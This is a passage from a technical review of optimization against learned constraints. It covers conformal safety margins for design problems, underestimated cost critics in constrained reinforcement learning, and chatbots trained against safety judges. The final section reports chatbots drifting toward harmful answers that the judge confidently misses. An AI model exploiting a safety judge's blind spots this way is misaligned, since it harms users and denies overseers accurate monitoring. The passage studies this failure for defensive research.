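Split conformal prediction is a standard way to choose a safety margin for such a model. The analyst fits ĥ to one part of the data and sets aside another m cases as a calibration sample. For each calibration case, the analyst computes the residual h − ĥ, which is positive where the model is too lenient. The analyst then sorts the residuals from smallest to largest and, to cover a share 1 − α of cases, uses the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the margin q̂. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, this is the 90th residual. The optimizer must then satisfy ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0.

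If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% probability that it is no larger than the margin. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and whatever the distribution of its errors.

O'Sullivan and colleagues show that finding this margin is itself a scenario problem with one variable. The analyst discards the r largest of m residuals and takes the smallest number that is at least as large as all the rest. A new residual exceeds that number with an average probability of (r + 1)/(m + 1), which is 10/100 when nine of 99 residuals are discarded. This formula accounts for the choice of the margin, but not for the optimizer's later choice of x, which includes all the problem's variables.

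In the earlier example with K deduction schemes, the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 10, so a margin of 12.8 covers 90% of schemes. If the company deducts the highest estimated limit minus 12.8, it breaks the law whenever the largest of the K errors exceeds 12.8. This has probability 1 − 0.9^K, which is 10% with one scheme, 65% with ten and more than 99.99% with a hundred.

### The assumption behind C-MICL

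*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) builds conformal margins directly into optimization problems. The method, C-MICL, uses a second model û(x) to predict how large the error of ĥ is likely to be at each option. The margin is a multiple of û(x), so it is wider where ĥ is less reliable. This gives a range of plausible values around each prediction, and the optimizer may choose an option only if the whole range lies within the limit. An option is covered if its true value falls inside its range.

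Ovalle and colleagues prove that an accepted option satisfies the true constraint with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 90% when α is 0.1. The optimizer's constraint accepts an option only if the model's range for it lies entirely within the limit, and an option is covered if its true value lies in that range. A suitable calibration ensures coverage of at least 90% both among options that truly comply and among those that truly violate the limit. To extend this coverage to accepted options, the proof assumes that within each group, whether an option is accepted is independent of whether it is covered. At least 90% of accepted options are then covered, and these must comply because their true values lie in ranges that are entirely within the limit.

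The assumption is very strong for options that violate the limit, although Ovalle and colleagues call it mild. If the optimizer's constraint accepts such an option, the whole range lies within the limit and the true value lies outside it, so the range can't cover the true value. Coverage among accepted violations is therefore zero, but the assumption requires at least 90%. Both can be true only if the constraint never accepts a violation, which is stronger than the theorem's conclusion. Applying the assumption only to options that comply doesn't fix the proof. If p is the share of accepted options that comply, the proof then shows only that p ≥ 0.9p, which is true for any p.

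The paper acknowledges that the assumption could fail if the permitted region is biased towards places where coverage is poor. It also describes some assumption of this kind as unavoidable, because the calibration data help to define the region in which the optimizer searches. To check the assumption, the researchers measured coverage on 1,000 fresh random cases from a simulated chemical reactor. Coverage was 95% among the cases that complied and 89% among those that did not. This confirms that the calibration worked for random cases, but it doesn't test whether acceptance and coverage are independent.

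C-MICL still did well in its own trials. Ovalle and colleagues solved 100 versions of the reactor problem with randomly drawn costs, using four types of model. With C-MICL, at least 90% of the chosen designs met the true requirement for every model type, whereas the models without a margin all fell below 90%. C-MICL also reached 90% on a version of the food-basket problem. These results are evidence about the problems and cost distributions tested, but the theorem gives little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

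### Exact coverage with any selected risk

Thind and colleagues prove that coverage of random options does not limit the selected risk. In their construction, each option is a point (u, v) with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and the calibration cases are spread evenly over this square. The true constraint is h = u + v − 1 ≤ 0, so an option complies if its coordinates add up to at most 1. The model omits u and estimates ĥ = v − 1. Its residual is therefore u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the margin that covers 90% of random options is about 0.9. With this margin, the optimizer must keep v at or below 0.1 but may choose any u.

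Every objective in the construction rewards a higher v, so the optimizer always sets v to 0.1. Some objectives also reward a low u, which leads to (0, 0.1), where h is −0.9 and the option easily satisfies the constraint. The others reward a high u, which leads to (1, 0.1), where h is 0.1 and the option violates the constraint. If a share p of the objectives reward a high u, the selected risk is exactly p, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

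Requiring more coverage makes the violation smaller but doesn't change the share of objectives that lead to one, which remains p. At 99% coverage, the margin is about 0.99 and the optimizer has to keep v at or below 0.01. The point (1, 0.01) still violates the constraint, by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

This model is never too strict, but Thind and colleagues show that an unbiased model gives the same result. The best estimate that ignores u is ĥ = v − 1/2, which is too lenient as often as it is too strict. Its 90% margin is about 0.4, and the optimizer ends up at the same two points.

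The theorem rules out any formula that bounds the selected risk by the coverage level alone. It does not imply that the risk is usually high, since p can also be zero. The risk depends on whether the objectives lead the optimizer to the part of the boundary where the estimated constraint is too loose. Coverage is a single average over all options, so it doesn't show where the uncovered ones are.

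### Why reweighting the calibration data fails

If the calibration cases differ from the options that the optimizer tends to choose, the analyst can give more weight to the cases that resemble those options. For example, if schemes involving patents make up 10% of the calibration cases but 30% of the schemes the software returns, the analyst could count each patent case three times as heavily and set the margin with the weighted residuals. In general, the weight is a likelihood ratio, which is an option's probability among the chosen options divided by its probability in the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues showed in 2022 that such weights can restore the conformal guarantee when a model's own predictions determine which inputs are tested next, as in protein design.

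Their result also requires that the chosen options have some probability of appearing in the calibration data. Thind and colleagues prove that this condition fails when the estimated constraint is active. Every chosen option then lies exactly on the surface ĥ(x) + q̂ = 0. A random calibration case has zero probability of landing on that surface, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of landing on a given line. The analyst therefore has no cases to give more weight, and the likelihood ratio doesn't exist.

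The unit square is an extreme example because the optimizer returns only two points, however smoothly the objectives vary, and a random calibration sample will almost surely contain neither. The ratio doesn't exist whenever the constraint is active for a positive share of the objectives, even if it is inactive for the rest.

The proof assumes that the residuals have a continuous distribution and that nobody adjusts the margin further with the same calibration data. It therefore doesn't apply to a short list of schemes, where the chosen one may well be in the calibration sample. If the software always returned the same scheme out of 1,000 equally common ones, that scheme would receive all the weight. The margin would then depend only on that scheme's residual, which the company could learn only through a ground-truth check of the scheme's limit.

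### Three simulated design problems

Thind and colleagues measured the selected risk in three design problems where a simulator can compute the true constraint. The first is the reactor that Ovalle and colleagues used, which turns methane into benzene and must produce a minimum amount. The second is the Williams–Otto plant, a standard test problem in chemical engineering, with a minimum product flow. The third is the water-network problem mentioned earlier, in which the optimizer chooses pipe diameters for a model of Hanoi's network. For each problem, they fitted the constraint model in five separate runs and optimized 200 objectives per run.

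| | Violations without a margin | Violations with a 90% margin | Coverage of random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% | 89–94% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% | 90–92% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% | 90–92% |

The margin covered about 90% of random inputs, as intended, but it barely reduced the violations. Six of the 15 runs had slightly more violations with the margin than without it, at most three more out of 200.

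Thind and colleagues fitted the models with a loss function that penalizes underestimates of h more than overestimates, so ĥ is too high, and the constraint too strict, at most of the training points. The violations therefore can't be explained by a model that was too lenient everywhere. The strict fit probably also explains part of the margin's small effect, because it left little for the calibration to correct. In the Williams–Otto plant, where the required flow is 0.64, the margin was at most 0.008, and in two of the 15 runs it was negative, which loosened the constraint slightly.

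The violation rates are hard to generalize because of how the objectives were chosen. Thind and colleagues drew them in equal numbers from five families, two of which deliberately steer the optimizer towards inputs where the model is too lenient. A company whose prices and costs are unrelated to its model's errors might see fewer violations. The rates show how little protection 90% coverage can give under unfavourable objectives, but they don't estimate how often a typical user would break a limit.

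### Is the optimizer's choice the cause?

A separate experiment on the two chemical plants avoids this difficulty, because its objectives have random weights drawn without regard to the model's errors. It also uses different models, a fixed formula and a neural network trained in the ordinary way, neither of which was fitted to be strict. Thind and colleagues tested each model with a constant margin and, for the reactor, separately with a C-MICL-style margin. They ran each of the six resulting configurations five times. Coverage of random inputs was between 89.5% and 99% in all 30 runs, but coverage of the chosen options was below 90% in 26 of them. Coverage of the chosen options was lowest, at 17% to 46%, for the reactor with the neural network and the C-MICL-style margin.

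These last figures seem at odds with the success of C-MICL on the same reactor. This may be partly because an uncovered option can still comply if it has room to spare, and is certain to violate the constraint only when the constraint is active. However, in a later comparison of margins with strictly fitted models and the mixed objectives, Thind and colleagues found that 33% of the reactor designs chosen with C-MICL violated the limit. The two teams used different fits, solvers and objectives, and neither isolated which of these caused their results to differ.

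The comparison with unchosen options equally close to the boundary, described earlier, was part of this experiment. Coverage of those options ranged from 79% to 100%, so the models were not simply worse everywhere near the boundary. (In three runs, Thind and colleagues found no comparable points.)

The comparison doesn't show why the model was lenient about the options the optimizer chose. The optimizer may have selected lenient errors from many errors of similar size. It may also have chosen extreme combinations of inputs, where there were few training cases and errors of every kind were larger. If sparse data were the only cause, keeping the optimizer close to past cases would prevent the violations. Fajemisin and colleagues describe a way to do this, called a trust region, which allows only blends of the cases in the data. When Thind and colleagues tried it on the two plants, between 4.5%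 and 31.5% of the chosen options still violated the limit, so sparse data are at most part of the cause.

The other control added a penalty that pulled the solver inward, toward the average of the training inputs with the lowest 15% of values of h. Only the objective changed, while the model and the margin stayed the same. Coverage rose with the weight of the penalty, so the loss of coverage must depend on where the objective sends the optimizer. Coverage was full at the highest weights, but nearly all objectives then lead to almost the same point, so this result mainly shows that the model was not too lenient there. The comparison with equally close points is better evidence that the choice itself matters, because it doesn't move the optimizer away from the boundary.

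Thind and colleagues also tried to restore coverage in the reactor by setting a higher target. The table shows the range over five runs with a constant margin.

| Target coverage | Formula, random inputs | Formula, chosen options | Neural network, random inputs | Neural network, chosen options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50–68% | 91–96% | 15–51% |
| 90% | 91% | 53–71% | 96–99% | 19–60% |
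| 95% | 96% | 58–78% | 96–100% | 46–74% |
| 98% | 97% | 63–80% | 99–100% | 46–84% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 99–100% | 76–96% |

With the formula, a target of 98% still left at least a fifth of the chosen options uncovered. At 99%, the margin covered all of them, but the objective values were 20% to 26% worse than at a target of 90%. With the neural network, even the 99% margin fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

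## What happens when reinforcement learning agents rely on learned costs?

In the design problems above, the optimizer searched for the best option under a constraint model that had already been fitted. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it has to learn the cost of its behaviour while that behaviour is still changing. An error in the learned cost therefore changes what the agent does next, which changes the data it learns from.

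### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s, such as the position of a robot and nearby obstacles, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward rₜ, pays a cost cₜ and moves to a new state. The cost might be 1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, that will

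maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here d is the cost limit, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The policy plays the part of the option x, and the true constraint is h(π) = J(π) − d ≤ 0. In the experiments below, the simulator reports the cost of each step exactly, so the agent only has to estimate the total cost still to come. (For language models, the cost of a single answer is often an estimate too.)

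The estimate comes from a cost critic, a neural network Q̂(s, a) that predicts the discounted future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It usually learns from temporal differences. When the agent moves from s to s′ at a cost of c, the critic shifts its prediction for (s, a) towards the target

c + γQ̂(s′, a′),

where a′ is the next action. The target is itself partly a prediction, which lets the critic learn from single steps instead of whole episodes.

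The agent also needs a price on cost, which is the adjustable weight described earlier, known as a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent favours actions with a high value of Q̂ᵣ(s, a) − λQ̂(s, a), where Q̂ᵣ is the predicted reward, and it regularly adjusts the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(Ĵ − d)}.

Ĵ is the estimated cost of the policy and η is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train a policy under a constraint. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier are called primal-dual methods.

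### One update, step by step

Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent is in a state where both available actions have a true future cost of 26. The critic's prediction for each action is independently either 22 or 30, with equal probability, so each prediction is right on average.

Because the policy is over the limit, the agent picks the action with the lower predicted cost. That prediction is 30 when both errors are positive, which happens a quarter of the time, and 22 otherwise. The average is 24, so picking the lower of two noisy predictions has moved the estimate from just above the limit to just below it.

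The temporal-difference target passes this bias to the previous state. If the step from there has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 26 = 26.74, but the average target is 1 + 0.99 × 24 = 24.76. More updates with new errors would average out the noise but not the bias. If the agent faced ten such choices in a row, the underestimate one step before the first choice would be 2 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰), or 18.9.

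The bias also affects the multiplier. With η = 0.1, a correct estimate of 26 would raise λ by 0.1, but an estimate of 24 lowers it by 0.1. Suppose λ starts at 1 and a shortcut past some obstacles brings 5 more reward than the safe route but 6 more cost. The agent avoids the shortcut at first, because 5 − 6 is negative. After two of these updates, λ is 0.8 and the shortcut has a net advantage of 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, so the agent takes it, and the policy goes from slightly over the limit to well over it.

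Unlike the optimizers in the previous section, the agent then observes the shortcut's actual cost, and the critic can correct its prediction. But the correction comes only after the violation, and by then the policy may be moving towards another action with an underestimated cost. Overestimates can last longer because the agent avoids actions with high predicted costs and so collects no data that would correct those predictions.

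### Minimizing cost and seeking reward

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe two ways in which selection can go wrong. One is the minimization in the example, which happens while the policy is over its limit. Most agents don't compare a short list of actions but adjust a policy network in small steps, so Gao and colleagues adapt an argument about rewards from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Let π be the policy that a small cost-reducing step would produce with a perfect critic, and π̂ the policy it produces with the actual critic. Writing Q for the true cost, and averaging over states,

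Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ is the better policy according to the critic, and the last because π is truly better. The middle inequality is the assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of π on average, and the conclusion may fail if it does.

Underestimated costs can also lead an agent to exceed the limit in pursuit of reward. Suppose one action has a reward of 10 and a true cost of 20, and another has a reward of 15 and a true cost of 30. With a limit of 25, the agent should take the first. If the critic predicts a cost of 24 for the second, the agent will take that one and exceed the limit by 5. This is the same selection effect as in the tax example. Here the chosen action itself violates the constraint. When the agent only minimizes cost, the action it picks may be no worse than the alternatives, and the damage comes from relaxing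 the penalty too early.

When a multiplier λ combines predicted reward and cost into one score, underestimating an action's cost by one unit raises its score as much as λ extra units of predicted reward. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the predictions of their rewards and costs all have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will then underestimate the cost of the action it picks by an average of 0.56λ/√(1 + λ²), which is 0 when λ is 0, 0.25 when λ is 0.5 and 0.40 when λ is 1. Raising the multiplier is the right response to a violation, but it also makes the agent select more strongly for underestimated costs.

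### Measurements in simulated robots

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the underestimation in 2024 with SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the widely used Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning that it learns from stored experience, much of it produced by earlier versions of the policy. This reduces the need for new data, but the critic has to predict the current policy's costs from what older versions did. On two simulated tasks, Wu and colleagues repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

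Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh experience, so old data cannot be the whole explanation. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) takes small steps predicted to stay within the limit. PID Lagrangian sets the multiplier with a control rule based on the current violation, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They computed the true values from 1,000 episodes under the current policy and found that both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments.

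Gao and colleagues then tested their own method, MICE, on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, training for ten million steps in each of six runs. In four tasks, a simulated robot had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas, or circle a point without crossing a boundary. In the other four, a simulated body earned reward by running but had to stay under a speed limit. MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks and stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the running tasks. Gao and colleagues plot these results as learning curves and don't give violation rates.

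MICE generally earned at least as much reward as the methods it was compared with. PID Lagrangian earned more on two running tasks and CPO earned more on one navigation task, but both exceeded the cost limit on those tasks.

### Several critics

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several critics on the same data from different random starting weights, and to replace the single prediction with

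mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation.

The spread between the critics measures uncertainty, so the agent adds a larger margin where their estimates differ more. Wu and colleagues used four critics for running tasks and six for navigation, with k = 0.5 in all tasks but one. When they set k to zero, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit.

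However, the agent also rules out some policies that truly satisfy the constraint. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a k limited the reward. To reduce this loss, Wu and colleagues added a penalty term that keeps the policy close to a good solution once training has found one. New data then accumulate around that solution, the critics' estimates converge there, and the margin shrinks.

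They also tried the method on a real advertising platform, where a program bids for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The program had to maximize the advertisers' total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment, and its policy could change only once a week. In the last two of the four weeks, the method missed these targets 18.2% and 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Its payments were also more than twice those of the best alternative. Caution evidently didn't reduce revenue here, but the methods differed in more than their critics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. The method's violation rate was also still too high to call it safe.

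Several methods guard against underestimated costs by making the estimates deliberately cautious. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a cautious critic and proves a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure during training, though the policy improves more slowly. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four predictions, so that a single low one can't make an action look safe. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. These agents need the caution more because they can't discover an underestimate by trying the action.

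However, critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement. When Gao and colleagues used the higher of two cost predictions in PID Lagrangian, the underestimation shrank but did not disappear, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), every method had six cost critics, but the baselines still did worse than the new method on every task. The new method was also stable with a single critic, so the number of critics doesn't explain its advantage.

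### A memory of unsafe states

MICE instead raises the predicted cost near states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. It stores these states and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones. A stored state at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost is the square root of the sum. Before scaling, the extra cost is about 3.2 if the new state matches all ten exactly, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. The critic then learns from the real cost plus β times this extra cost.

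MICE compares the critic's estimate with the discounted costs that the current policy has actually incurred, then raises the factor β if the estimate is too low and lowers it if the estimate is too high. Part of its success may therefore come from this comparison and not from the memory. To test whether any added cost would work, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant was thus a poor substitute, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of adjusting β.

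Gao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the true cost after each update:

J ≤ d − I + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here, I is the expected total of the added costs, φ limits the size of the update, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring the sign. An action's cost advantage is how much more it costs than the current policy's average in the same state. The bound is lower than the one for CPO by I. With the settings used in the experiments, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400ε. Even if ε were only 0.1, the bound would permit a cost of 165 − I where the limit is 25, so the proof guarantees little about how safe the policies are in practice.

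The memory slows training because the agent has to search it at every step. Comparing each state with more neighbours made the policies safer but took more computation. More seriously, the agent has to enter unsafe states before it can remember them. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe experience is too expensive. They also note that real cost signals may be noisy, whereas their simulators gave exact costs.

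### Exploration when costs are rare

Off-policy agents often explore by trying actions that might turn out better than predicted, which can take them into costly states even when the policy they are learning is safe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, a method that limits this exploration. COX-Q shortens an exploratory step if the full step would take the predicted cost above the limit. In a state where the predicted cost is already over the limit, it looks for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost.

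Li and colleagues' exploration strategy kept training costs near or below the cost limit on running tasks. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, it made little difference compared with the same agent without it. The critics underestimated costs early in training, when violations also occurred. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, not exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. Limiting exploration can't do much about underestimation because the limit depends on the same critics, and they state that their derivation assumes accurate cost estimates.

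They also trained agents to drive in simulated traffic, with a cost of 10 for each collision, departure from the road or serious traffic violation. The table shows how many of 2,000 test runs ended in a collision and how many timed out because the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. ORAC is an earlier method that explores without a cost limit.

| | SAC-Lag | Wu and colleagues | ORAC | Li and colleagues |
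|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194, 2 | 186, 1 | 97, 887 | 99, 0 |
| Intersection | 33, 0 | 23, 1 | 18, 12 | 12, 0 |
| T-junction | 55, 0 | 36, 17 | 28, 86 | 21, 5 |

ORAC had about as few collisions as COX-Q when overtaking, but 44% of its runs timed out. It also had between 1.9 and 3.2 times as many collisions and departures from the road during training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once because training was slow, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. Even COX-Q at the intersection had 12 collisions and 2 departures from the road, an average cost of 0.07 per run before discounting.

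### How much of the bias comes from selection?

The experiments show that cost critics' estimates can be far too low, but selection is only one possible reason. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists others, including randomness in the environment, neural networks that generalize too broadly, and targets based on actions outside the training data.

Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, isolated the effect of selection in a very small task by adding zero-mean noise to predictions of reward. The estimates settled above the true values when the target used the highest noisy prediction, but the noise had little effect when the target used the average over the current policy's actions. The same should hold for costs, except that using the lowest noisy prediction would make the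 estimates settle below the true values.

The critics in Wu and colleagues' method use the average, not the minimum, so noise that changes at every update should do little harm. The policy can still select for an error, but only if the error lasts long enough for the policy to shift towards the affected action. The worked example above, in which the agent picks the lowest prediction outright, overstates how quickly the bias builds up in such a method.

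Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*. They trained agents on a running task with a speed limit and held the multiplier on cost fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The critics tended to overestimate cost at 0, where the agent ignores it, and to underestimate it at the three positive values. This change is what one would expect if selection lowers the estimates, since an agent favours low predicted costs only when the multiplier is positive.

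Selection on cost errors alone would give no bias at a multiplier of 0, so something else must have caused the overestimate. In this task, running faster increases both reward and cost. If the critics overestimate how fast an action will make the robot run, they may overestimate both reward and cost, and an agent that seeks reward will favour that action. The test does not fully isolate the effect of selection, because changing the multiplier also changes the policy and the states it visits.

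Some of the measured underestimation probably does not come from selection. Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that a critic with random initial values is likely to start below the true value in high-cost regions. Rare costs prolong this stage because the agent sees few examples to learn from. On one navigation task, even the cautious estimate of Wu and colleagues was not above the true cost early in training, which they attribute to the rarity of costs. More training on the same data does not always fix the problem. When Wu and colleagues increased the updates per step for competing off-policy methods on two tasks, rewards improved but compliance with the limit did not.

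Violations can also occur when the critic is accurate. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how the multiplier lags behind the policy. The multiplier is still small when a violation begins and still large after it ends, so the policy swings back and forth across the limit. Their method updates the multiplier from the costs of sampled episodes, so critic errors don't affect that update, but this does not by itself remove the delay.

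The limit applies to the total cost from the start of an episode, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many off-policy methods compare it with the average of the critic's predictions over stored states from all stages of an episode. When Zhang and colleagues used this average instead of predictions for starting states only, one simulated robot stayed far below its limit and another went far above it.

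A low average estimate also doesn't always lead to violations. CPO estimates a new policy's cost by adding a predicted change to the current policy's cost, and it computes that change from cost advantages. If the critic underestimates the cost of every action in a state by 10, the advantages stay the same, because each is a difference between two predictions for that state. Only errors that differ between actions can make the agent prefer the wrong one. Gao and colleagues plot the average bias over various states, so their curves don't show whether the bias was larger for the actions the agent came to prefer.

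Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compared chosen actions with similar unchosen ones, as Thind and colleagues did for chemical plants, but researchers could do this in a simulator. They could pause training, pick pairs of actions with the same predicted cost in the same state, one that the policy is likely to choose and one that it isn't, and run many episodes from each. If the critic underestimated costs more for the likely actions, that would suggest that the policy was selecting actions whose costs were underestimated. Equal underestimates would suggest that the critic makes these errors regardless of which actions the policy chooses.

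## What happens when a language model is trained against a safety judge?

The simulators in the robot and driving experiments can measure constraint violations exactly, but no instrument can do that for the harm in a chatbot's answer. A developer who wants to limit that harm needs a second model, the safety judge, to estimate it. Training then uses the judge's scores to steer the chatbot, so it may favour harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe.

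### Safe RLHF

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took harm out of this score and made it a constraint. Annotators labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these data to train a reward model R(y, x) and a cost model C(y, x), where x is now the user's prompt and y is the answer.

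A positive cost means that the answer is harmful, and a negative cost means that it is harmless. Let y₁ be the more harmful answer of a pair, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The cost model learns by minimizing

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above the cost of the other, and the remaining terms push each cost to the correct side of zero.

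Ideally, C(y, x) ≤ 0 would hold for every answer the chatbot might give. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, note that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average instead:

maximize E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. They enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, as in the constrained Markov decision process.

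A limit on average cost can still allow a seriously harmful answer. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. A later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). The cost model C is also only an estimate. Du and colleagues write the true cost as a separate, unknown function c*. In the notation of the earlier sections, c* corresponds to h and C to ĥ.

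In three rounds of training, the cost models gave 96%, 85% and 86% of test answers scores with the correct sign. Training against these imperfect estimates still reduced the share of answers that annotators found harmful, from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% for the final one. Each round began with new prompts and newly labelled answers, which may have helped, because an error that training exploited in one round could show up in the data for the next.

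Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize this cost model for reacting to alarming words more than to meaning. It gave an unsafe score to an answer that refused to help someone steal government data but contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". They warn that harmful answers without such words can pass. That error is more serious during optimization, because a chatbot could learn to drop the words and keep the harmful content. They also trace some errors to the loss function. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero, into the unsafe range, merely because another answer is safer.

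### A judge's score as the reward

A developer can also use an existing judge instead of a cost model. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe. Jev returns only the probability p that an answer is harmful. The researchers turned p into a reward in two ways. The probability reward is 1 − p, and the yes-or-no reward is 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

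They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps per run. At each step the model answered 32 prompts eight times each, for a total of 76,800 answers per run. About 40% of the prompts asked for something harmful. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, and on these Jev rewarded the model for not refusing. Some runs added a score for helpfulness. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, scored all the answers as an outside reference, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored many of them, but neither model's scores affected the reward.

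A cheap judge like Jev often works with a stronger judge that reviews only the uncertain verdicts. Lee and colleagues called a verdict confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. This was the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were right in at least 95% of 100 calibration cases. An answer with p of about 0.07 or less therefore passes as safe without review, and a harmful answer that passes this way is a confident miss.

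Before training, the researchers tested Jev on 1,609 answers that people had labelled. Jev was confident about 81% of them, and about 98% of those verdicts were right. But it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%), and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% would have cut these misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but the stronger judge would then have had to review 63% of all answers instead of 19%. The next version of Jev had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms.

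### Concentration and escape

Lee and colleagues track two quantities during training. The share of passed harm is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful answers. The amount of passed harm is the same number divided by all answers to harmful prompts. The two are linked by

amount = share × rate of harmful answers,

so the share can rise while the amount falls, provided that harm as a whole falls faster. The researchers call this concentration, because the remaining harm collects where the judge can't see it. They call it escape if the amount itself rises significantly, meaning that the 95% interval for the change lies above zero.

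The table compares the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299. An answer counts as harmful if Qwen3Guard labels it "unsafe". Harm and passed harm are percentages of all answers to harmful prompts.

| Model and reward | Harm | Passed harm | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 14% → 18% |
| Llama, probability | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 13% → 32% |
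| Llama, probability, weaker optimization | 15.3 → 5.9 | 1.69 → 1.04 | 11% → 18% |
| Llama, probability, weaker optimization | 15.4 → 5.9 | 1.57 → 1.09 | 10% → 18% |
| Llama, probability, stronger optimization | 10.8 → 2.5 | 1.91 → 0.77 | 18% → 31% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 7.7 → 3.0 | 1.25 → 0.47 | 16% → 15% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 13.2 → 1.7 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 11% → 28% |
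| Qwen, probability | 13.6 → 4.5 | 1.62 → 1.19 | 12% → 26% |
| Qwen, probability | 13.0 → 3.7 | 1.14 → 0.45 | 9% → 12% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 12.5 → 2.5 | 1.34 → 0.42 | 11% → 17% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 14.1 → 1.3 | 1.02 → 0.03 | 7% → 3% |
| Llama, yes-or-no | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 14% → 24% |
| Llama, yes-or-no | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 10% → 30% |

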